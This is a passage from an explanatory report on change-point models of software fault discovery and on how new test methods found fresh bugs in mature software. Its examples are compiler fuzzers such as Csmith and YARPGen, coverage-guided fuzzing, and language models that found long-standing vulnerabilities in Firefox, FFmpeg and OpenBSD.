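m(t) = a(1 − e^(−[b₁τ + b₂(t − τ)])).

The discovery rate changes by a factor of b₂/b₁ at τ, but the total number of faults found doesn't jump. Suppose the testers of program A get a better tool on day 20 that doubles the detection rate from 0.05 to 0.1. With 37 faults remaining, the discovery rate rises from 1.8 to 3.7 faults a day. By day 40 the team has found 95 faults, which would have taken until day 60 without the new tool.

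In *Performance analysis of software reliability growth models with testing-effort and change-point* (2005), Huang combined the change point with testing effort. The detection rate then applies to each hour of testing instead of each day, so extra hours alone don't create a change point. Huang had in mind a manager who buys an automated tool or new technology, or hires more people, to find the additional faults needed to meet a reliability target.

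### Dating the change

An analyst who knows when the testing changed can simply enter the date. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2006), in *Software reliability growth model with change-point and environmental function*, did this, arguing that a company can keep track of its testing strategy and resources. (Jing Zhao, who led that work, is not the Zhao of 1993.)

Otherwise the analyst has to estimate τ from the failures. The usual approach, maximum likelihood, chooses the constants that make the observed failures most probable, often by following the slope of the likelihood to its peak. This is awkward for τ because the likelihood jumps when a trial value of τ moves past a failure and switches that failure from one detection rate to the other. Chang concluded in 2001 that this sort of irregularity ruled out the classical likelihood methods for data on the times between failures. He instead used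 least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the cumulative count, and reported that it performed well on simulated and real data.

Nagaraju and colleagues kept maximum likelihood but avoided the slope problem by trying nearly every failure in the record as the change point, fitting the other constants each time, and keeping the version with the highest likelihood. They tested this on SYS1, a widely used record of 136 failures over 88,682 units of testing. In the table, a lower Akaike information criterion (AIC) is better. The score falls as the likelihood rises and increases with each extra constant.

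| Model | Constants | Best change point | AIC | Sum of squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goel–Okumoto | 2 | None | 1,953.6 | 9,346 |
| With a change point | 3 | Failure 16 | 1,938.3 | 3,169 |
| Also allowing fixes to add faults | 5 | Failure 94 | 1,942.2 | 952 |
| Also allowing fixes to fail | 7 | Failure 94 | 1,946.2 | 26,321 |

Adding the first change point clearly improves the model. It lowers the AIC by 15 points, and Nagaraju and colleagues treat a difference of more than 2 as meaningful. They did not count τ as a constant, but counting it would add only 2 points.

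The date of the change is much less certain. The model places it at either failure 16, after about 1 per cent of the testing, or failure 94, after about 41 per cent, depending on whether it allows fixes to introduce faults. An analyst looking for the cause would therefore search a very different part of the project's records in each case.

The more complicated models also illustrate overfitting, in which a model fits chance variation in past data so closely that it predicts future data worse. The model with five constants follows the count most closely, but its likelihood is hardly higher than that of the model with three. The model with seven has a slightly higher likelihood than either but misses the count badly. Those two results are hard to reconcile, and a calculation error may be partly responsible. Adding change points also risks overfitting, because each one gives the analyst another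 date and rate to adjust. A model with a change point after every failure could reproduce any record but predict nothing. Nagaraju and colleagues recommended the simpler models.

### Two applications

Zhao and colleagues reported a fit of Huang's combined model to the PL/I database project. Following Huang, they put the change point at about week 6 of 19, but they named no event that would explain it. The estimated detection rate fell from 0.047 to 0.041 per processor hour. The estimated total was 398 faults, compared with the later count of 358. Huang and colleagues' logistic-effort model had already given an estimate of 394 without a change point.

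The fit had an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The plain Goel–Okumoto model had an R² of 0.987 but estimated a total of 761, so R² barely distinguishes two very different forecasts. Zhao and colleagues also listed sums of squared errors, but their figure for the Goel–Okumoto model is a tenth of what their constants produce.

Behera and Agarwal's *A Software Reliability Prediction and Management Incorporating Change Points* reprints the weekly figures, which show a much larger change than the fitted rates do. The testers found 7 faults in about 5 processor hours in weeks 5 and 6, then 65 in under 8 hours in weeks 7 and 8. Discovery per hour had risen sixfold just after a short plateau, yet the fitted detection rate went down, because the first four weeks had been even more productive and a model with a single step averages over these changes.

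Behera and Agarwal fitted a different change-point model to the same data, and their detection rate rose from 0.25 to 0.44. They also estimated that developers introduced one new fault for every five found before the change and one for every two found afterwards. Huang and colleagues had estimated about one per hundred on this project. Behera and Agarwal's detection rates are on different scales from Huang's, and their published error figures contradict each other, so their version deserves less weight. Even so, a fitted change point evidently does not establish whether testing became more or less effective.

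Inoue and Yamada's *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment* covers a case in which the cause of the change was recorded. Testers found 39 faults in a Windows program over 21 days, and on day 17 the company changed the tester and added staff. Inoue and Yamada entered day 17 as the change point and estimated that the detection rate then rose about fourfold, from 0.11 to 0.46 a day. They gave no measure of how well the model fitted.

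According to their fitted curve, the team found about five faults in the last four days, compared with about two expected at the old rate. When two are expected, chance alone would produce five or more about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a change would be rather weak if its date were not already known.

Their estimate implies that one or two faults remained on day 21. But suppose the new team found each fault no faster than the old tester had, and could also find eight or nine faults that he would always have missed. That team would also have found about five faults in four days, and about nine would remain. Four days of data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The model allows only the speed of detection to change at τ, so fitting it always produces the first explanation.

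### The 400-fault program after day 60

The same limitation matters far more in the 400-fault program. By day 60, the old method had found 95 of the 100 faults it could detect, and the fitted Goel–Okumoto model predicts only 5 more.

On day 60 the testers switch to the second method, which can reach all 305 remaining faults, and they find about 15 in the next day. The count is now 110, above the fitted total of 100. Under the old fit, the chance of ever finding 15 more faults was less than one in 4,000.

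Adding a change point to the old fit doesn't change the total number of faults it predicts. As t grows, m(t) approaches *a* whatever the value of b₂, so even a very high detection rate would only reveal the last 5 faults sooner. Allowing the whole shape of the curve to change at τ doesn't change the prediction either, because both parts of the curve still share one total. Nagaraju, Fiondella and Wandji (2019) tried this with ten data sets in *A heterogeneous single changepoint software reliability growth model framework*, and by AIC the models that changed shape fitted better than their single-shape counterparts on six of them.

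The analyst can refit the model once the new method has produced some results. By day 70 the testers have found 215 faults. If the finds exactly match their expected values and the analyst sets τ to day 60, the standard change-point model estimates a total of about 285 faults, still far below 400. It also fits the first 60 days badly, showing the discovery rate falling from about 2.1 to 1.4 faults a day when it really fell from 5 to 0.25. The model attributes the early slowdown to the whole program running out of faults, which the later finds contradict. This bad fit is evidence that the new method has reached different faults.

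A better approach is to fit a separate curve, with its own total and rate, to the faults found since day 60. The true total for that curve is 305. After ten days, the 95 per cent interval for the total has a lower limit of about 170 and no upper limit, because discovery has not yet slowed enough to show where the total will level off. After thirty days, the interval is about 260 to 380. The team had no results from the new method on day 60, and it needs weeks of them to estimate roughly how many faults the method can reach.

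Some change-point models, including Behera and Agarwal's and the larger ones in the SYS1 comparison, do let the total *a* grow, to account for faults that developers introduce while fixing others. An analyst could use one to fit the jump on day 61, but would then be counting faults that had been in the program from the start as faults introduced during fixes.

### Why the change point does not identify the cause

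A project can change in several ways at once. *Change-Point Models* (Kapur, Pham and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who, after two days of testing, adds a highly skilled tester, changes the testing strategy and brings in an automated tool. A single new detection rate combines all three effects, but the team's other records can help separate the possible causes.

| Cause | What changes | Evidence to look for |
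| --- | --- | --- |
| More testing | Hours worked per day | The jump disappears when the team plots faults against hours |
| More skilled staff | Faults found per hour | The new testers account for most of the rise, using the old method |
| New code | The number of faults in the program | Most of the new faults are in the new code |
| A new method | The faults that testing can reach | The new faults are in old code, and the old tests cannot trigger them |

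The difference between the last two matters most for the 400-fault program. New code can raise the discovery rate even if the old code was tested thoroughly, but a burst of faults found in old code after a change of method means that the earlier plateau was misleading.

A model can also find a change point when the testing has not changed. Suppose a program has 50 easy faults, each detected at a rate of 0.2 a day, and 50 hard ones, each detected at 0.02. The average rate per remaining fault starts at 0.11. By day 30 the testers have found almost all of the easy faults, and the average has fallen to about 0.02. They have used the same tests for the same hours throughout, but a model with two rates will fit the record of detected faults better than a model with one. Such a mixture could explain a change point like the one in SYS1, where the detection rate fell.

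Steakelum, Nagaraju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Covariate Software Defect Discovery Models to Explicitly Characterize Changepoints* that searching for change points after testing makes little sense, because they result from deliberate decisions, such as starting to test a new block of code. Their model instead includes information about those decisions, such as estimates of the code's size, test coverage and defect density. They report that it accurately predicts how long a team will need to reach a target discovery rate, even when the rate shifts during testing. A team can estimate these figures in advance if it has added many similar blocks of code, but a team about to try a testing method for the first time has no comparable history to draw on.

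## What happened when mature software met new ways of generating tests?

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run, provide an unusually good record of what new testing methods find. GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source C compilers, are mature and come with large test suites. Since about 2008, researchers have tested both with a series of random test generators, and the discovery of faults has repeatedly sped up after slowing. Each rise could come from new code in the compilers, more computing, or a method that triggers faults the earlier ones missed.

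### Csmith

Csmith was the first of these generators to find bugs on a large scale. Yang, Chen and colleagues ran it for three years and described the work in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). It is hard to generate random C programs that have only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several results. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different results, so a difference would not show that either had a bug.

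Csmith builds each program from the top down. At each point it picks at random from the constructions that C allows there, checks the new fragment for hazards such as a pointer to a variable that no longer exists, and discards it if it is unsafe. It also wraps arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow while the program runs. The program prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables.

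The testers compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If two compilers produce the same checksum and a third produces a different one, the third is almost certainly wrong, so nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. This method found a bug in the version of GCC that came with a release of Ubuntu Linux. The compiler miscompiled a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

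Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. This included CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Its bugs were in the parts they had not proved.

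Most of this burst of bugs probably came from testing a wider range of programs. Adding the random programs to the compilers' own test suites hardly increased code coverage, so Csmith was mostly running code that the old tests had already run, but with unusual combinations of language features.

New code mattered too. In another experiment, the team compiled the same million random programs with successive releases of each compiler. Between GCC 3.4.0 and GCC 4.0.0, which brought a major change to the compiler's internals, the share of compilations that crashed rose from about 0.05 to 4.8 per cent. Because the tests were the same, the compiler must have caused the rise. Failures increased about a hundredfold, but the number of distinct internal errors, which is closer to a count of faults, rose only from 7 to 11.

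As developers fixed the reported bugs, Csmith found fewer new ones. LLVM's crash rate fell from 4.6 per cent in version 1.9 to 0.002 per cent in version 2.8. According to the post *200 Compiler Bugs* on Regehr's blog, GCC and LLVM had already become largely immune to the tests when the total reached 200 bugs, after about two years, although the testing tool was still improving. In July 2019 Regehr reported that a million Csmith tests, run overnight, had produced no crashes or miscompilations in LLVM.

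### Equivalent variants

In 2013, long before that overnight run, a team at the University of California, Davis, began finding many more bugs in both compilers, mostly by editing programs that Csmith had written. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) builds on the fact that if part of a program never runs on a given input, deleting it cannot change the program's output on that input. But the compiler cannot determine which parts will run, so it has to analyse and optimise the edited program afresh.

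Orion, a compiler-testing tool, runs a program once and records which lines execute. It then randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run, typically making about eight variants of each program, and compiles the variants at several optimisation levels. If a variant's output differs from the original's, the compiler has made a mistake. This method needs only one compiler, because the original program's output serves as the correct answer.

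One of the programs came from GCC's own test suite and compiled correctly everywhere. It contained a function with ten checks, each of which would stop the program if it failed. None failed, so Orion could delete some of the stop commands. The shortened function was small enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy into the place that called it. This copying combined two optimisations that did not work correctly together, and the compiled program went wrong. The developer who fixed the bug called its root cause "very, very concerning".

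In eleven months Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as distinct bugs, marked 35 as duplicates and had not yet responded to the other 13. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, which is usually more serious than a crash because the user may not notice. Csmith had found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC over several years, and Orion found 46.

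More computing is an unlikely explanation, since most of the testing ran on two machines with 24 processor cores between them. New code is harder to dismiss. Le and colleagues also tried each test on older releases, with these results:

| Compiler | Confirmed bugs | Also in the newest stable release line tested | Also in a release line from around the end of the Csmith study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
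| GCC | 79 | 34 (version 4.8) | 1 (version 4.5) |
| LLVM | 68 | 44 (version 3.3) | 4 (version 2.9) |

The same tests, then, could not trigger most of these bugs in compilers from around 2011. Some of the bugs may already have been there, hidden by the way the older versions handled the test program, but many were probably new. New code helps explain why there were so many bugs left to find, but not why Csmith had missed them, because testing with Csmith had continued in the meantime. All but four of the 195 reports came from variants of Csmith programs, and none of the original programs had triggered a bug.

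Given enough time, Csmith alone might have found many of the bugs, because deleting a few statements from a Csmith program often leaves a program that Csmith could also have generated. If so, Orion triggered faults fairly often that Csmith would have triggered only rarely. Orion was also limited to changing code that didn't run. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016) introduced a way to change the code that does run as well.

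### Generators with different habits

Csmith guarded against overflow by wrapping arithmetic operations in function calls, but the wrappers made it hard for compilers to recognise the arithmetic patterns that many optimisations look for. A later generator avoided the wrappers by working out in advance which expressions were safe. In the post *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, Regehr listed 13 bugs that the generator had found in GCC and LLVM, and expressed some surprise that mature compilers still made such simple mathematical errors.

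He also thought that almost any new generator would find bugs Csmith could not, because its designer makes many small choices, such as how large functions should be, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. He agreed with a commenter that comparing the number of bugs found by the new tool and by Csmith was not entirely fair, since compiler developers had spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found but had not yet fixed those the new tool could find. Another comment described testers who switched from random testing to model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible states, on file systems of about 10,000 lines. They found few new bugs.

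Regehr and two colleagues then built their own generator, YARPGen, on the same principle. As it writes a program, YARPGen calculates the value of every expression and replaces any operation that would be undefined with a similar one that is safe. It also skews its random choices using what its makers call generation policies. One policy might fill part of a program with bitwise operations, and another might reuse the same constants, to create patterns that certain optimisations act on.

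In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020), Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported finding 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler over two years. YARPGen covered less of the language than Csmith in some respects, since its programs had no function calls and, outside an experimental version, no loops. They concluded that a generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, not because the compiler has none left.

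The totals alone are not enough to prove that, because the compilers had kept changing. At least 18 of the GCC bugs were in a checking feature that the Csmith study's ordinary optimisation settings would not have exercised. An experiment on nine LLVM crash bugs gives better evidence, because both sides used the same compiler and the same amount of computing. Livinskii and colleagues ran YARPGen for 72 hours with the policies and 72 hours without them, on the same kind of 32-thread machine, and counted how often each bug appeared.

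| LLVM bug number | Times triggered with policies | Times triggered without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30256 | 21 | 0 |
| 29058 | 9 | 0 |
| 30775 | 1 | 0 |
| 32525 | 1 | 0 |
| 27873 | 23 | 2 |
| 32284 | 153 | 21 |
| 33560 | 1,853 | 1,720 |
| 27638 | 57,029 | 67,976 |
| 32316 | 5,843 | 27,922 |

Four bugs appeared only with the policies, though two appeared just once, which could easily be luck. Bug 32316 became almost five times rarer, so skewing the choices towards some faults can make others harder to find. The comparison also favours the policies somewhat, because the nine bugs came from a campaign that had used them. Even so, changing how the generator made its choices clearly altered which bugs a given amount of computing would find.

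The experiment began with 22 bugs, but YARPGen could not trigger 13 of them again within 72 hours, so Livinskii and colleagues excluded them. A second team running the same tool for three days would have missed more than half of these known bugs.

YARPGen also exposed 11 bugs that developers had only partly fixed. The test in the original report no longer failed, but other tests still triggered the same fault. Like Csmith, YARPGen found its bugs while increasing coverage by almost nothing. Adding its tests to LLVM's own raised the share of lines executed from 87.61 to 87.72 per cent.

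A rewritten version of YARPGen that could generate loops properly found another 122 bugs, as Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*. Some were in GCC and LLVM and others were in compilers for data-parallel languages, so the additional bugs came from testing new compilers as well as from generating loops.

### Fuzzing guided by coverage

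Csmith and YARPGen write every program from scratch and learn nothing from the last one. AFL and LibFuzzer, two widely used fuzzers for software of all kinds, use each run to guide the next:

1. The tester supplies some starting inputs, or seeds, such as a few small image files for an image library.
2. The fuzzer picks one and alters it at random, for instance by flipping bits or deleting a block.
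3. It runs the program on the altered input and records which branches of the code execute and roughly how often.
4. If the input reaches a new branch, or runs a known one noticeably more often, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and may alter it again later.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a developer to examine.

In their overview *Fuzzing*, Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury (2020) explain that this feedback gradually takes the fuzzer deeper into the code. Testers usually add sanitizers, which insert checks into the program to expose errors that would otherwise pass silently.

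Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to crash the earlier program, which fails only when one 32-bit number has a particular value. Coverage feedback makes this fault easy to find if the program checks the number one byte at a time, with a separate branch after each. An input with the first byte right reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the second byte. Once the fuzzer is altering the right place, each byte takes about 256 tries, or about 1,000 for all four. If the program instead compares the whole number in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new branch, so coverage feedback doesn't help.

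Google began running fuzzers continuously on its own and other people's software in December 2016, using more than 25,000 machines. According to Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser by 2020, and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects through a service called OSS-Fuzz. These totals mix all three causes, because projects kept joining and changing their code while the fuzzers ran.

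A separate Google test suite gives a clearer picture of individual bugs in long-established libraries. It contains 25 programs, including the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite, each in a version with at least one known vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities take weeks of fuzzing to find. Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer on each program 20 times, for six hours each time. It found the vulnerability in c-ares, a networking library, within 20 seconds every time, but never found the ones in the font library HarfBuzz or the colour library lcms.

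Böhme and Falk also saw how saturated OSS-Fuzz's own inputs had become. When LibFuzzer started from the seeds that the projects supplied, it often stopped discovering new behaviour almost immediately, so they had to delete the seeds to have a discovery curve to study.

### The Solidity compiler in 2020

Groce and Regehr dated each change of method in their fuzzing of solc, so a cause can be suggested for each set of finds. They counted the issues they submitted to the project, nearly all of which were real bugs. The last column below is an interpretation.

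| Period in 2020 | What changed | What the fuzzers found | Probable cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | Fuzzing began, with standard AFL and a modified version | A few bugs at once, then nothing new for some days | First use of the method |
| From 21 February | New mutators | More bugs, then a long gap | Inputs that the old mutators rarely or never produced |
| The following weeks | No change of method reported | A few bugs after more than a month and over a billion compilations | More computing |
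| From 14 May | Seeds from the whole test directory, not just the syntax tests | Several new bugs, some in the SMTChecker component | Wider reach |

The May rise is the easiest to explain, because the old seeds had left SMTChecker untested. The cause of the February rise is less certain. The new mutators may have made new kinds of input possible, or just made unlikely ones common. Groce and Regehr note that new code can also end a period of saturation, and a compiler in active development is always gaining new code. A tester could rule this out by running the old and new fuzzers on the same version of the compiler.

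AFL's measure of progress would not have shown the plateaus, because all of the many fuzzer runs kept finding new paths through the compiler.

### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk found that a yield as low as a few bugs from more than a billion compilations is typical of fuzzing. They analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. But finding more bugs in the same time meant multiplying the number of machines again for each equal increase in bugs. Every additional bug might, for example, require doubling the number of machines.

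They simulated thousands of machines by taking records of single runs and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if the fuzzer had worked that much faster. This makes the first result true by construction and the second optimistic, because real machines lose time coordinating with one another.

The explanation lies in how unevenly tests trigger bugs. If a random test triggers bug *i* with probability pᵢ, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is therefore the sum, over all the bugs, of

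1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Suppose one test in two triggers the first bug, one in four the second, one in eight the third, and so on. After n tests, the fuzzer has probably found the bugs that more than one in n tests trigger, and probably missed the rest.

| Tests run | Bugs found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| About a thousand | 10 |
| About a million | 20 |
| About a billion | 30 |

Each doubling of the testing finds one more bug, so the last ten bugs take a thousand times as much testing as all the earlier ones. Real bugs are less evenly spaced, but Groce and Regehr's power law has a similar effect.

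Böhme and Falk apply their law to an imaginary case. Google has tested on 25,000 machines for a month without finding anything, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most about five more. For an attacker with 5 million, twice Google's number, Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding one at about 15 per cent or less. That looks too low, because five bugs for every hundredfold increase works out at about 0.75 bugs for a doubling. Either way, an attacker would have to spend heavily to find bugs just by using more machines than the defender.

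The law holds for a given fuzzer, however, and an attacker can use a different one. In the YARPGen experiment, the policies triggered bug 32284 about seven times as often, an increase that would otherwise have required about seven times as much computing. If the old fuzzer cannot trigger a bug, pᵢ is zero for that bug, and adding machines will not help find it.

When Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer AFL on the XML library libxml2, coverage began to rise unexpectedly fast late in the runs. They extended the runs to 90 days and found two distinct phases of growth, the second faster than the first, although they had changed neither the fuzzer nor the program.

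## What did language models find in software that had already been tested for decades?

A fuzzer records at most which parts of a program an input reached. A skilled person can read the source code and work out which unusual input would break it, but few people do this well and it takes a long time. By 2026, developers were using language models to read code in much the same way, often in software that fuzzers and experts had examined for decades. The best record of the results comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser.

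Mozilla already fuzzed Firefox every day, employed its own team of attackers and rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws. In May 2026, Mozilla charted its security fixes by month in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and Willison (2026) listed the figures in a short post with the same title. The figures cover fixes of every severity and from every source.

| Period | Security bugs fixed |
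| --- | --- |
| 2025 | 17 to 31 a month, 258 in total |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mozilla fixed slightly more security bugs in April than in the previous fifteen months combined, when the total was 420.

Mozilla fixed 136 bugs in the first half of 2025 and 122 in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the figures do not show that discovery was declining. A low, steady rate like this could come from a nearly clean program whose developers kept adding a few faults that testers then found, or from a program with hundreds of old faults that the testers' methods rarely triggered.

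### How the models searched

Mozilla had tried language models before, including GPT-4, by asking them to read risky code and list its vulnerabilities. They produced too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The newer approach requires the model to prove each claim by making the program fail. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models:

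1. The testers put the program and its source code on an isolated system.
2. A model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
3. Separate copies of the model each take a different file, starting with the most promising, and receive a short instruction to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, writes a test and runs it. If the test fails to confirm the hypothesis, the model can revise it and try again.
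5. Another copy reviews the resulting report and discards bugs that are real but unimportant.

Mozilla built its own version on top of its fuzzing equipment and added steps to remove duplicates and pass bugs to the right engineers.

This procedure changes how testers choose tests more than how they recognise failures. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer, a sanitizer also used with fuzzers, can confirm them reliably. AddressSanitizer would still miss the leap-year billing fault. A model that reads code might find that fault, but testers would need another way to confirm it.

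### From 22 vulnerabilities to 271

Anthropic first searched Firefox with a model called Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that bug, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

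Over two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Every report described a real bug, but only 22 were security vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Mozilla then used Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It also broke down the rest of April's fixes, though it gave only rough shares for three of the sources:

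| Source | Bugs fixed in April |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other language models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

The models account for roughly four-fifths of the total. But fuzzing and Mozilla's other internal methods alone produced more fixes than all sources combined had in any month of 2025, and so did outside reports alone. Some outsiders may have been using models too. Mozilla was also working unusually hard, with more than 100 people contributing code to the effort. And because the chart counts bugs when their fixes ship, several weeks of discovery could appear in a single month. These factors make the rise in April look more sudden than the underlying discovery was, though they can hardly explain a twentyfold increase by themselves.

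### Why fuzzers had missed these faults

One bug in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, was 20 years old, and another, in the code for labelling groups of form fields, was 15. Neither came from new code, but Mozilla published details of only a small sample of the bugs found.

A fault in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, shows how a bug can survive heavy fuzzing. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices from zero and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, but FFmpeg also uses 65,535 to mean that no slice owns that part yet. This is harmless in ordinary frames, which have only a handful of slices. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of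 that slice and writes outside the memory it should be using.

Programmers made the original mistake in 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability that remained for 16 years. According to MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Those runs would have counted as covering the line, but none supplied the rare condition that makes it fail.

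A fuzzer that starts from an ordinary video would have to add tens of thousands of valid slices to one frame. If each added slice has a 99.9 per cent chance of being valid, and one bad slice spoils the frame, the chance of getting 65,536 valid slices is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁸. Coverage feedback would help little, because each extra slice mostly runs the same code as the one before. But someone who reads the code can notice that the table has a limit and the slice counter does not, and write a program to generate exactly the right number of slices.

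Reading the code can thus supply the input that triggers a rare bug, which Groce and Regehr said testers usually lack. Fuzzers had also missed a similar fault in Firefox for years. It involved a web page table with more than 65,535 rows, and an extremely small test triggered it.

The oldest fault that Carlini and colleagues described was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, where reports of long-standing flaws had declined years earlier. It involved the way computers tell each other which parts of a transmission have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, meaning data it has sent but the other computer has not acknowledged. Two mistakes combined to make it crash:

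- OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start.
- It compared positions using 32-bit numbers that wrap around, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. If an attacker put the start about halfway round from the real position, OpenBSD would conclude that it came both before the gap and after everything already acknowledged.

OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list and try to attach a new entry to that deleted gap, which crashed the machine. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD computer that accepted ordinary internet connections. The code dated from 1998, so the fault was about 27 years old.

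Anthropic found it during a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

Other faults were difficult for fuzzers because the test had to imitate an attacker who had already broken into part of the program. Firefox runs websites in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain the damage if an attacker takes control of it. To look for ways out, Mozilla let the models change the sandboxed process's code to behave as if an attacker controlled it. Another test imitated a malicious DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. A fuzzer that only generates web pages cannot do either, however long it runs. Mozilla had developed some fuzzing techniques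 for the sandbox boundary but said the models covered it much more thoroughly.

### Cheaper effort or wider reach?

In *The zero-days are numbered*, its April announcement of the 271 fixes, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. It had also found no kind of vulnerability that humans could discover but the model couldn't. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* concluded that the speed was the remarkable part, since the bugs were not exotic. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), which reported the earlier 22, had emphasised the falling cost of finding vulnerabilities.

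If Mozilla is right, two of the earlier explanations for a low discovery rate applied to Firefox at once. Its fuzzers had already found most of the faults they could find in practice, as in program B. Expert code reading could reveal many more, but Mozilla had too few experts to read most of the code closely, so for that method Firefox resembled program C. The models made it practical to read thousands of files closely.

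Mozilla's judgement is hard to test, though. Almost any bug looks discoverable once someone has explained it, and no expert is known to have reported the 20-year-old one. Even if human experts would have found a bug after another 50 years, that would not have helped a manager deciding whether to release next month.

An experiment at Anthropic gives better evidence that the choice of model mattered, not only the amount of attention the code received. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. They graded the worst crash in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two grades and one in grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two grades,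 a handful in grades 3 and 4, and ten in grade 5.

The targets and the number of attempts were the same, so a larger team cannot explain the difference. But equal numbers of runs may use different amounts of computing, and one fault can cause several of the crashes counted. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the models were clearly finding failures in projects that had been fuzzed for years.

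### How much has anyone else confirmed?

Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in other software. At the time, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic paid security contractors to check the reports before sending them out. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports, and a rating within one level of it in 98 per cent. This agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic hired the contractors, and Anthropic's estimate for the remaining thousands assumes that the 198 reports were typical.

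Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. A match does not establish that the vulnerability is real.

The Firefox findings have much stronger support. Mozilla's engineers reproduced the bugs, rated them and shipped fixes. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described these results as important data in a dispute over whether Anthropic was exaggerating its model's abilities. Mozilla was a partner with early access, so it was not disinterested, but it had to do the work of fixing the bugs.

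Mozilla normally bases a high rating on the kind of memory error and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it, so the rating does not mean that anyone has shown how to attack a Firefox user with the bug. A real attack usually has to combine several flaws to get past the browser's layers of protection.

### The finds after April

Mozilla's next two quarterly newsletters give no monthly totals to compare with April's 423. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (Mozilla, 2026) says only that hundreds of vulnerabilities were found with Mythos Preview. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say that many recent releases contained more security fixes and that Mozilla still uses language models to find vulnerabilities.

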